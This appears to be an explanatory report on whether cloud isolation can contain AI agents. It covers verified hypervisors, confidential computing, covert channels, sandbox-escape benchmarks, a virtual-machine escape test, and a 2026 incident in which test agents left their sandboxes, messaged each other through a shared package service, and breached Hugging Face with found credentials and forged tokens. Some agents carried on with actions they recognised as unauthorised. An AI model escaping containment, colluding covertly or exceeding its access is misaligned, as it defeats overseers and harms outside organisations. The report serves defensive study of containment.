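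Checking the proof mechanically would be easy. Only a small part of a proof assistant's code can create theorems, so a reader does not have to trust the people who wrote the proof. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop could check an earlier version of the proof, about 250,000 lines long, in half an hour. Reviewers would need much longer to decide whether the theorems mean what customers think they mean, because they would have to read the definitions of an observer and a permitted flow and compare the model of the processor with the real one.

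### seL4 and other verified systems

The best evidence that such proofs work in practice comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers used Isabelle to prove that its C code matches an abstract description of what the kernel should do. The proof was about 250,000 lines long when they announced it and has grown a great deal since. AWS reports that they have observed no bugs in the verified parts, though they still test the unverified parts and the assumptions that they cannot express mathematically.

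That record is impressive for a kernel, since ordinary kernels need security fixes all the time. It is weaker evidence about a public cloud, where the kernel must separate large numbers of strangers, any of whom can rent a machine and attack the kernel for months. seL4 presumably has not had to do this, since AWS says its engine is part of the first verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

Before AWS split its hypervisor in this way, Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, divided KVM into a small core and a larger set of services that the core does not trust. This let them prove security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core. Their design suggests that a provider might be able to get such a proof without abandoning KVM, though Firecracker's users would benefit only if the machines they rented ran a version verified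 this way.

### Failures that no hypervisor proof would prevent

The Isolation Engine enforces separation between virtual machines, but other systems determine who owns each machine and which resources it may use. Suppose the control plane accepts a forged request and starts a machine for an attacker from a copy of the victim's disk. The engine would then work as specified, protecting that machine's memory from everyone except the attacker.

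A proof of the hypervisor's correctness would not have helped with the worst failures in Azure either, because neither CosmosEscape nor the Entra ID flaw required an attacker to break a hypervisor. It also would not have helped with Google's blank policy or AWS's missing network address.

Rain is closer to the kind of attack a better hypervisor can prevent. But AWS's hypervisor kept guests' data out of Rain's reach through good architecture, without a formal proof. The Isolation Engine extends that approach by denying more of the hypervisor access to guests' data, which may matter as much as the proofs.

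### Confidential computing

Customers who rely on the Isolation Engine must trust a small piece of AWS's software. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust the provider's software. The processor encrypts a tenant's memory while programs are running and keeps the key where the hypervisor cannot read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software started there, which the customer can check before sending any secrets.

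Arm's traditional security model was not built for confidential computing, so supporting it requires changes to the processor, the memory controllers and the software above them (Mordaunt, 2026, *Confidential Computing on Arm*).

AWS uses a different approach for its ordinary machines. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, says that no person or system can log in to the servers or read a guest's memory. Customers still have to trust that AWS built the servers that way. AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, which protect a program from the customer's own administrators. An enclave is a separate virtual machine that takes at least one whole core and some memory from the customer's main machine.

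A program inside an enclave can still be insecure despite encryption and separate memory. Trail of Bits (2024) warns in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* that if an enclave handles only one connection at a time, one user may be able to block the others. Drean, Gomez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) note in *Citadel* that trusted execution environments also remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks that exploit speculative execution. They add that completely separating these environments inside the processor would prevent them from sharing memory with other programs, which many need to do.

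### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, two research groups showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the encryption using cheap hardware. Both attacks use a device placed between the processor and its memory.

Battering RAM, from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven, needs a circuit board that costs about $50. It defeated Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type that many data centres still use. TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix, works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory and costs under $1,000. It extracted secret keys, including some that Intel's hardware uses to sign attestations.

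A stolen attestation key is worse than one leaked document because whoever holds it can attest that an unprotected machine is secure, and the signature will be valid when a customer checks it. The same weakness affected NVIDIA's confidential computing for graphics processors, which relies partly on attestations from the main processor.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. That is a reasonable engineering limit, but it is awkward because confidential computing is supposed to protect the customer from the provider, whose staff can get to the servers. Locked data centres and background checks reduce the risk, but the customer has to rely on the provider to enforce them.

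These attacks matter much less for containing an AI agent, because a program inside a virtual machine cannot fit a circuit board to the server without a human accomplice. They are a bigger problem for an AI company that wants to keep its model secret from the cloud provider that runs it, a use of confidential computing that Wilson's talk promotes.

### Protecting the guest or containing it

Confidential computing protects a guest from its host, whereas containment requires protecting the host, the other tenants and the rest of the internet from the guest. When tenants share a server, a barrier that keeps a neighbour from reading an agent's memory also keeps the agent from reading the neighbour's, so the Isolation Engine is useful for containment. But its confidentiality and integrity theorems cover guests' private data, not what an agent can send over a network connection or do with a password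 someone has given it.

Confidential computing can still help an overseer. An operator could keep a signing key in an enclave, so an agent outside it could request signatures but not copy the key. Before giving an agent any credentials, the operator could use attestation to confirm that the agent's machine started with the approved software. And encryption doesn't stop the host from switching a machine off, provided the control plane is working.

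The disadvantage is that encrypted memory also hides the agent from its overseer. On an ordinary hypervisor, an overseer who controls the host can inspect a guest's memory from outside, where the guest cannot easily interfere. Confidential computing is designed to prevent such inspection, and so is AWS's system. If Liguori's description is accurate, AWS could not read an agent's memory even if the customer who owned the machine asked it to.

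The overseer would still see the agent's network connections and how much computing it used, though the agent might encrypt what it sent. To see more, the operator would have to run a monitor inside the same virtual machine as the agent. An agent that gained administrator rights there could disable the monitor or feed it false information, and nobody outside could read the memory to check.

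## What changes when the tenant is an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The model usually runs on one set of servers, and its commands run in a sandbox elsewhere. To a cloud provider, the tenant is the company that operates the agent, and that company is responsible for containing the agent.

The argument for using cloud isolation to contain AI agents depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that containment demands no more of the boundary than tenant isolation does, and the second is that an agent is no harder to contain than a hostile customer. The argument is that providers already run code from strangers, some of whom are hostile, and an agent's commands are just more untrusted code, so a boundary that is good enough for hostile strangers should be good enough for an agent.

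### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Engineers already knew how to stop the program from reading files the customer had not opened to it. But the program has to read some data to do its job, and it might pass that data to its author. Unlike a wrong answer, such a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

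He described three kinds of leak. A program can write to storage that its author reads later. It can hide a few bits in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, an unintended signal such as the load it puts on the machine. Another program can measure changes in the load and read a message from them. A suitable code will get the message through even if the effect is faint.

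Forbidding a program from calling any other program would prevent it from leaking, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed instead that a confined program should keep no memory between uses, and that any program it calls should be either trusted or also confined.

Agent sandboxes can easily break both rules. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) treats a sandbox that persists across users as a route for contamination between sessions, and recommends a new one for every session. The rule about other programs is harder to follow. Agents often install software from a package service, which is a complicated program with its own network connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach whatever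 that service can reach.

Covert channels are the hardest kind to close without slowing the system. Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that operators could close the other two kinds with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much a covert channel can carry. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, takes this approach by sending requests in fixed time windows and padding outputs to fixed sizes. Some information can still leak because an agent can encode a message in its choice between two equally good summaries.

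Such a limit, like the slowness of side-channel attacks, protects large files much better than small secrets. At one bit a second, a covert channel would carry about 10,800 bytes a day, enough for several pages of text or more than 300 cryptographic keys of 32 bytes each. A one-terabyte copy of a model would take about 250,000 years to send.

### Copies that cooperate

Ordinary tenants have little use for covert channels because a customer who wants to send data to an accomplice can use the internet. Providers therefore worry more about side channels, where the victim leaks data unintentionally. An agent without network access has more reason to look for a covert channel, and its accomplice could be another copy of the same agent in a sandbox with more access.

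Operators often run many copies of an agent at once. Human conspirators normally have to agree in advance where to leave messages, but copies of one model may independently think of the same place because they had the same training. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately began communicating through a shared package service, and many of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

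The package service was a storage channel, a kind that Lampson considered fairly easy to block once it is identified. The service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. An operator who worries only about signals in processor caches could overlook a much simpler channel like this one.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) required that experiments running at the same time or on the same hardware have no side channel through which to communicate. They also wanted a reset that returns the hardware to a clean state, and logs that the AI cannot alter. No software available at the time met all their requirements.

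Tenant isolation doesn't automatically separate copies of an AI agent from each other. All the copies belong to one customer, so the provider has no reason to keep them apart. They may share an account, a storage volume or a physical server. A dedicated host can make this worse by putting one customer's virtual machines on the same physical server.

### How an agent differs from a hostile customer

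A cloud provider expects attacks from people who open accounts to carry them out. An AI agent's operator is usually honest, but the agent may still do harm because it misunderstands a task or finds a way to cheat. It may also follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or file it reads, which is called prompt injection. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents' code, reports that a growing share of agent failures comes from such untrusted data. Vetting the code in advance would not help much, because the agent writes its commands as it works.

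Few people used to have the skill to break tenant isolation, as the small circle of researchers behind the Azure flaws suggests. If one copy of a model has that skill, every copy has it. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an agent escaped three times, which is part of the evidence that current models can break out of an ordinary virtual machine. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI warned organisations to stop assuming that limits on human attention and coordination will hold attackers back.

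Agents also get more attempts at escape than a hostile customer, who has to pay for each machine and may lose the account if the provider notices. An agent's attempts are part of the operator's normal workload, which the operator pays for. OpenAI's tests in July involved tens of thousands of agents. Most agents will never try to escape, but among that many, some probably will.

Permitted channels matter more to an agent's operator than to a cloud provider. Providers let most customers connect to the whole internet, because they can protect each customer's data from other tenants without blocking those connections. An operator has to restrict them without making the agent useless. According to *Sandlock*, coding agents need access to model providers, package registries and documentation sites. They may also need credentials, and an agent with the password to a company's email can do serious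 damage without escaping its sandbox.

The risk of prison can deter a human attacker, but the law doesn't deter an agent in the same way. It can still give the agent's operator a reason to take more care. Training may restrain an agent somewhat, but not reliably. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that recognised an action was probably unauthorised and continued, while others refused to take part.

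A single failure could also do much more harm. A leak between tenants exposes data, which can be disastrous for the victims, but the provider can fix the flaw and keep operating. An agent that escapes might attack other organisations or steal the files needed to run the model elsewhere. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy warned in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that in many scenarios there would be no second chance.

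That warning applies mainly to an AI that can keep running after it escapes. Most agents that break out of a sandbox still need the operator's model servers for every decision, so they stop if the operator shuts those servers down, though any programs they have left on other machines may continue. To keep running, an agent would need a copy of the model or access to another one. The servers that hold the model therefore need stronger protection than the sandbox that runs the agent's commands.

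### Powers that favour the operator

Operators can control agents in ways that a public cloud provider couldn't control its customers and stay in business. An operator can read an agent's commands, pause it, delete it, deny it any network connection or reset its machine.

OpenAI used several of these powers after it traced the Hugging Face breach to its agents on 20 July. It blocked outbound network access and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family responsible and locked away the models. On 29 July it found another version and shut that down too, which shows that an operator can shut down only the copies it knows about. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they were not running on those tests. It believes they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

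An operator can also keep secrets from an agent. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2017 that this is easier than in ordinary computer security, because researchers control everything the AI learns from. That argument is weaker for today's models, which learn from huge amounts of public text and may know a sandbox's source code well. The operator can still hide local details, such as what triggers an alarm.

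*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that uses some of these powers. It puts the agent in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another, so an agent that takes over its whole machine still cannot switch the supervisor off. All the agent's network and file requests go through the supervisor, which checks them against the operator's rules, holds the credentials and keeps the logs. On a development board, file performance fell by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more.

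Airlock does not stop an agent from misusing a service that the rules allow, and some timing and covert channels remain. It also depends on the supervisor and the hardware working correctly. *Kairos* (2026), another design that treats the agent as fully hostile, similarly assumes that it monitors every channel and that the host and monitor have no faults. The flaws in cloud services and processors show how easily these assumptions can fail.

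Stronger containment interferes more with the AI's work. Babcock and colleagues classed containment mechanisms as light, medium or heavy by how much they hinder that work, and counted virtual machines and firewalls as light. A heavy mechanism might let the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions, and they expected competing developers to reject anything that restrictive. It is also hard to know in advance how much containment is enough, because tests that would reveal a dangerous ability may themselves be dangerous.

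### Repeated attempts and shared causes

A small chance of escape per run may still be too large when an agent runs many times. Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of ending in an escape, a figure chosen for illustration and not an estimate for any real sandbox, and that runs are independent. The chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is then about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). To keep that below 1%, the operator would need to reduce the chance per run to about one in 100,000.

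A second layer of protection helps much less if a single failure can defeat both layers. Two independent layers that each fail 1% of the time fail together only 0.01% of the time. But suppose there is also a 0.2% chance of something that defeats both, such as a flaw in a kernel they share or the theft of an administrator's password. The chance of total failure is then about 0.21%, which is 21 times higher. A third layer with the same weakness would barely help, so the operator should address the shared weakness first.

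*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example about AI safety techniques, and its math also applies to sandboxes. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

Real runs are not independent either, because a flaw in a sandbox affects every run on the same software. In OpenAI's tests, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second did the same on its own later that night. The table shows three ways to get a 0.1% chance of escape per run, again with invented numbers.

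| Reason for the 0.1% chance per run | Chance of any escape in 1,000 runs | Likely number of escapes, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Each run has its own separate chance of success | 63% | 1 or 2 |
| There is a 10% chance of a flaw, which each run would find 1% of the time | 10% | About 10 |
| There is a 0.1% chance of a flaw, which every run would find | 0.1% | All 1,000 |

The average is one escape per 1,000 runs in every case. A shared flaw makes it less likely that any agent will escape, but if one does, many may escape together. The middle case becomes much worse if the first agent to find the flaw can tell the others. If it can't, the operator has a chance to notice the first escape and fix the flaw before the next one.

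A record of safe runs is also less reassuring when the model changes. A flaw that an older model never found may be obvious to its successor, so 1,000 safe runs with the older model are weak evidence about the newer one. The 0.1% combines the chance that an agent tries to escape with the chance that it succeeds, so training that makes attempts rarer reduces the risk even if the sandbox stays the same.

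### Hardening or delay

Many security engineers would conclude that isolation is sound but needs hardening. OpenAI takes this view in its report, arguing that agents have made attackers much more capable without changing the basic rules of security, and that limited permissions, separate networks and strong authentication still work if no single control has to be perfect. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with a second set of network controls outside them, and is building tools that use its own models to look for gaps. Many basic improvements are still possible elsewhere, since anecdotal evidence in *SideKernel* suggests that most users of coding agents run no sandbox.

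Others think isolation can only delay a capable agent. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look hard for holes. The verdict in Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) is "It won't work", but the passage it quotes in support concerns only an off-the-shelf virtual machine. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues described containment as a way to test AI systems while researchers worked on making them safe without it, not as a long-term solution.

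The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders can remove flaws faster than agents learn to find them. Hardening is more likely to work where the boundary is small and rarely changes, because defenders may eventually run out of flaws to fix. It is less likely to work in a large control plane that engineers change every day. Even a delay is useful if somebody is monitoring the agent. A sandbox that holds for ten hours helps if an alarm goes off after one hour and the operator can still stop the agent, but not if nobody checks until the following week.

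## Tests of AI models against containers and virtual machines

In 2026 researchers ran several controlled tests in which they told AI models to escape from containers and virtual machines. In one test they also planted the flaws that the models could exploit. The results are therefore good evidence of what models can do, but they don't show how often an agent doing ordinary work would escape.

### Containers with planted flaws

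The University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scenarios. In each, a model works inside a container and has to read a file outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which also holds the file, so a model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine. The virtual machine had no known flaws, and the researchers did not test whether a model could escape it.

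Each of the 18 containers had a deliberate weakness. Eight had bad settings or excessive permissions, and the other ten had catalogued flaws that became public between 2016 and 2024. A carefully configured and fully patched server would have none of these weaknesses. An expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and two other experts, working separately, mostly agreed to within one point.

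The researchers told each model that it was in a container and had to escape, but not which weakness the container had. They also told it that it was helping an ethical security company and had permission. The model usually had administrator rights inside the container, and it had an internet connection but no search tool. Nobody was monitoring it, so it did not need to hide. Nine models made five tries at each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per try. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

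The best models escaped in nearly every try at the six easiest scenarios, which the experts thought a professional could finish within half an hour. These scenarios involve mistakes people often make when setting up development tools in a hurry. On the seven scenarios of middle difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time. No model solved any of the five hardest, but each had only 25 tries at those five, and 25 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%.

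The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. This pattern holds for the scenarios as a group, but a particular flaw may stay out of reach until the budget passes some threshold. In some scenarios, nearly all the successful tries used a similar number of tokens, so a model that stopped earlier would have failed no matter how often it tried. In others, success came after widely varying amounts of work, and many short tries might do as well as one long one. Many tries cost only about $1, and an operator who runs thousands of short-lived agents should worry more about this second kind of flaw.

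The researchers also gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that named the weakness. The hint helped both models a lot when their budgets were small. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. So finding the flaw is a large part of the work for some models, and they can skip it when a new flaw is publicly announced.

Some failures may have had more to do with willingness than with skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its tries, against 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues report in their appendix that GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failures and often asked for proof that it had permission. This points to a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, which is that newer training may have weakened the model's ability to work as an agent. An operator might welcome the reluctance, but it comes from the model rather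 than the sandbox, and a different prompt might remove it.

Models also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended. Two of these escapes used default login details the researchers had left on the virtual machine. The team included container security specialists who were designing a test of this problem, so an ordinary company setting up a sandbox quickly will probably leave more gaps.

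### Newer models on the same test

The first results went out of date within about two months. The researchers updated the paper with newer models and gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens. The newer models included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

| Model | Tokens per try | Tries that ended in escape | Failed tries in which the model broke its sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
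| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% | None reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | None reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | None reported |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% | 19 of 30 |
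| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 14 of 14 |

(The percentages for the last four models are calculated from the number of failures the paper reports, out of 90 tries each. The paper's update gives Opus 4.5 a score of 56%, perhaps because 13 of its tries ended in technical errors.)

Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five tries, including the five that no earlier model had solved. Part of the improvement must come from its token budget, which was 40 times larger, so the table doesn't show how much better the models themselves had become. Either cause should worry anyone relying on a container, because a company can buy more tokens at any time and a better model usually arrives within months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after it released Opus 4.5.

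In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox and could do nothing more. The paper counts these as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the attempt. That seems fair if the operator investigates crashes. But if the operator's software restarts the agent in a new container, the crash hardly hinders the agent.

Once a model solves every task in a test, the test can't measure how much better a stronger model is. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, this misled people comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Both scored close to the maximum on many tests, which hid that the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. Developers have since replaced all the models in the table with newer ones. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions that AISI also has a private set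 of scenarios, which may be more informative about current models than the public ones.

SandboxEscapeBench shows that an agent will probably find an old flaw or a careless setting if a container has one. Marchand and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat a plain Docker container as inadequate by default. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it. The paper excluded attacks on hypervisors, so it gives no evidence of how safe that minimum is. All the planted flaws were already public, so the benchmark also does not show whether a model could escape from a container with no known weakness.

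### An ordinary virtual machine

In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits used early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to test a hypervisor. The target was the kind of virtual machine the researcher would normally use as a sandbox, running under QEMU and KVM on a Linux computer. The model, working as an agent, had to read a file outside the virtual machine. After each success, the researcher updated more of the computer's software and had the agent try again.

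| Attempt | Software on the host | Result | Status of the flaws the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | As the researcher normally ran it | Host crashed | One known but unpatched |
| Second | Newest kernel that the Linux distribution offered | Escape | One known but unpatched, one fixed upstream but not shipped |
| Third | The same kernel source, with the latest QEMU and networking library | Escape | Three previously unknown, one fixed upstream but not shipped |
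| Firecracker | Not stated | Host crashed, no escape | Kernel flaws, all fixed upstream |

(Upstream means the developers who write the original software. A distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, packages their work and sends it to users, often after a delay.)

The researcher counts three escapes, but only two were completed, because the first attempt did not reach the file. About an hour after that attempt began, the host froze, and text still on the screen showed that the agent had been trying to exploit Januscape, a KVM flaw made public a few weeks earlier. The researcher had no doubt that the attack would have worked after some more revision. That may be right, but Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* mentions a published demonstration that could already crash a host from inside a virtual machine, so the crash alone is not evidence that the agent had got further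 than the public code.

The second attempt succeeded because fixes are slow to reach the systems that need them. The researcher had installed every kernel update that Debian 12 offered, but Debian 12 is an older version that changes little, and its networking library still had a known flaw. The agent also used a bug that upstream developers had fixed without identifying it as a security problem, so distributions had little reason to hurry with the fix. An agent that reads the source code can work out what such a change was for and look for machines that don't have it yet.

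Delays of this kind are common. Januscape became public on 4 July 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) tracks the flaw in Amazon Linux, the distribution that AWS offers its customers. It lists fixes released between 20 and 27 July, and two kernel versions still had none. Anyone running their own virtual machines on an affected kernel was exposed for at least 16 days after disclosure, while GPT-5.6-Cyber needed about an hour to build its unfinished attack.

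The third attempt is the most important because three of the four flaws the agent used were zero-days, which installing patches promptly would not have removed. The agent worked for about 12 hours with very little help and abandoned several approaches before producing a reliable escape. It also found four other flaws that it did not use, three of them unpatched at the time. The fourth flaw in the successful attack had been fixed upstream, but the host still ran Debian's kernel, which lacked the fix. Trail of Bits doesn't say whether the agent could have escaped without that flaw, so it is unclear whether a fully updated host would have contained the agent.

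### Firecracker and other microVMs

The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, but it froze the machine by exploiting flaws in the Linux kernel. Upstream developers had already fixed all of those flaws, so a current kernel should have prevented those crashes. Trail of Bits concludes that Firecracker is a substantially harder target but might also have failed given more time.

That conclusion is reasonable, though a single failed attempt is weak support for it. The write-up gives no figure for how long the agent worked on Firecracker. A stronger reason to believe the conclusion is that some of the flaws used in the successful escapes were in software that Firecracker doesn't use. But two of the four flaws in the third attempt were in KVM, which Firecracker also depends on, and the crashes show the effect of that dependence. Where many tenants share a server, freezing the host would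 stop all their microVMs, even if none of their data leaked.

A 2026 flaw in Firecracker itself might have let an administrator inside a microVM run code on the host, but only under further conditions. In its bulletin, AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting the flaw but did not say whether an AI model had found it. The flaw was in an optional component, so users with the default settings were safe, and AWS reported that none of its own services was affected. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes another flaw, in the companion program that confines Firecracker if a tenant breaks out. Neither bulletin is evidence that anyone escaped from a microVM, but both show that even a small, carefully built program needs patching.

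DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that agents escaped from lightweight virtual machines (microVMs) after OpenAI told them to attack its own training systems. Some of the agents had source code to work from. Agents in separate microVMs also communicated through shared hardware when asked to. Firecracker's one good result therefore doesn't show that microVMs in general are secure.

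### How the set-up affected the result

Several features of the Trail of Bits test could have made escape easier, but not all of them did. The researcher had switched off some of the host's protections against processor flaws. The agent noticed and tried to exploit this, but the method was too unreliable and played no part in either escape. The old distribution mattered more, since the second escape depended on it entirely and the third in part.

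The agent also ran outside the virtual machine and logged in to it from the host. The researcher chose this arrangement because a crash was likely, and planned to check any final attack for cheating. Running on the host could have given the agent information about the host's software that a program confined to the virtual machine would have had to discover or guess. A confined program would also have had fewer chances to escape. The researcher's main job was to restart the computer whenever the agent froze it, so the agent lost only some time when an experiment failed. In SandboxEscapeBench, a crash ended the attempt.

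Unlike most agents, the one in this test used a model designed for security work and was explicitly told to escape. An agent asked to fix a website may never look at the hypervisor, and a general-purpose model might be less skilled at attacking it if it did. These differences significantly limit what we can conclude from the test about accidents. They matter less for prompt injection, because the attacker can supply the instruction to escape.

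The test also cannot provide a success rate, because it involved only one researcher and one computer. Two escapes from a virtual machine prove that the agent could defeat that set-up, but they don't show whether it would usually succeed or was lucky in which flaws it found, or how it would have done against a different hypervisor. SandboxEscapeBench has far more data, with 803 completed attempts in its first round alone, but the flaws it tested were planted. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent found existing flaws in software that people were using, which partly makes up for the small number of attempts.

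### What carries over to commercial clouds

The flaws can affect commercial clouds. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* report that Januscape potentially exposed virtual machines on Google's Intel-based servers that can run one virtual machine inside another. A tenant on such a server might have been able to take over the physical host. On 6 July 2026, Google was installing a fix on its servers worldwide without restarting customers' machines, and had seen no evidence of exploitation. A month later, it announced that it had fixed a second KVM flaw that could have allowed an escape.

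The delay that allowed the second Trail of Bits escape applies much less to Google, because a provider that maintains its own hypervisor can install a fix without waiting for a distribution to package it. Google told customers who run their own hypervisors that they would have to wait. For known flaws, a large provider's virtual machine is probably much safer than the one in the test. But fast patching doesn't protect against a flaw that only the agent has found, and the third escape shows that a model can find such flaws in hypervisor software, including KVM, in about half a day.

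An attacker in a commercial cloud would work under worse conditions, because it could not see the host from outside or ask somebody to restart it. If it froze a server running other customers' machines, the provider would notice the outage and might trace it to the account responsible. An agent could avoid most of this risk by first perfecting its attack on a private copy of the software, provided the copy was close enough to the provider's version. The big providers modify their hypervisors and don't publish all the changes, which makes an accurate copy harder to build. The Rain researchers still managed to attack both Google's and AWS's hypervisors without inside information.

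None of these tests involved a public cloud's own hypervisor, let alone a formally verified one such as AWS's Isolation Engine. They also left out the provider's other services. SandboxEscapeBench included the software that manages containers, but not a commercial control plane, side channels or attempts to persuade staff. Trail of Bits tested only one computer.

Those omissions matter because, in the public record, hypervisors have not been the weakest part of tenant isolation. Between 22 June and 13 July 2026, Google Cloud published bulletins on three cross-tenant flaws in its services and attributed none of them to a hypervisor. One leaked other customers' request logs from App Engine, which hosts web applications. Another let users of Firebase Studio, a development tool, download other tenants' source code. The third, which Google rated critical, could have let an attacker take over other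 tenants' code repositories in BigQuery and two related products.

An agent with a cloud account could look for such flaws without escaping its virtual machine or crashing anything. No agent in these tests had that opportunity. Researchers could test this safely on the same terms as the Rain experiment.

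## Incidents and disclosed flaws in sandboxes used for AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had told to solve cybersecurity exercises broke out of containers and into another company's systems, which nobody had told them to do. The agent in the Trail of Bits test, by contrast, had explicit instructions to escape. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that agents had also attacked outsiders during tests. The agents were taking hacking tests, mostly with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so these incidents are weak evidence about what an ordinary coding assistant would do, but much better evidence about which boundaries fail.

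### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent had its own container, which was supposed to separate it from the other agents and the internet. Agents sometimes needed to install software. According to OpenAI (2026), the only network access it gave them was to Artifactory, an internal package service that fetched software from the internet for them. All the agents shared this service.

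| Boundary | How agents got past it | Dates (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Between one agent's sandbox and another's | They left messages in the package service | From 12 May, and again from 8 July |
| Between the sandboxes and the internet | They exploited flaws in the package service | From 26 May, and again from 8 July |
| Between a container and the virtual machine around it | Two agents gained full control of the virtual machine | 9 July |
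| Between Hugging Face's users and its production systems | They used credentials they found online and flaws in the processing of datasets | 11 to 13 July |
| Between the package service's container and its server | They exploited a published flaw in the Linux kernel | 19 July |

Some agents broke out of containers. OpenAI says in its technical report that on 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox, and METR's investigators also found that agents had worked out how to leave their containers. On 19 July, other agents escaped the package service's container and took over the server it ran on. OpenAI does not report that any agent got past a hypervisor.

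The container escapes may not have mattered much to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had reached the internet through the package service the day before any of them took over a virtual machine. The second agent to take one over was still restricted by OpenAI's network controls, and it also used the package service to get around them. A stronger sandbox would have kept agents out of the virtual machine, but they could still have reached the internet through the package service as long as it had flaws and an internet connection. OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, gave a different impression, describing agents moving through the research network until they found a machine with internet access.

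Once online, agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their exercises. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset. These gave the agents roughly an ordinary customer's access to a shared service, which a security researcher can get by opening an account.

Hugging Face then failed in much the same way as the Azure services that researchers had broken into. The shared machines that process users' uploaded datasets held credentials for its production systems. On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset and obtained some of the credentials. Agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the machines. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Wiz had also reached shared infrastructure at Hugging Face in 2024, by uploading a malicious model.

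The agents copied four private code repositories and some private datasets. One agent used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge a token, then downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Storm-0558 had also used forged tokens to open mailboxes.

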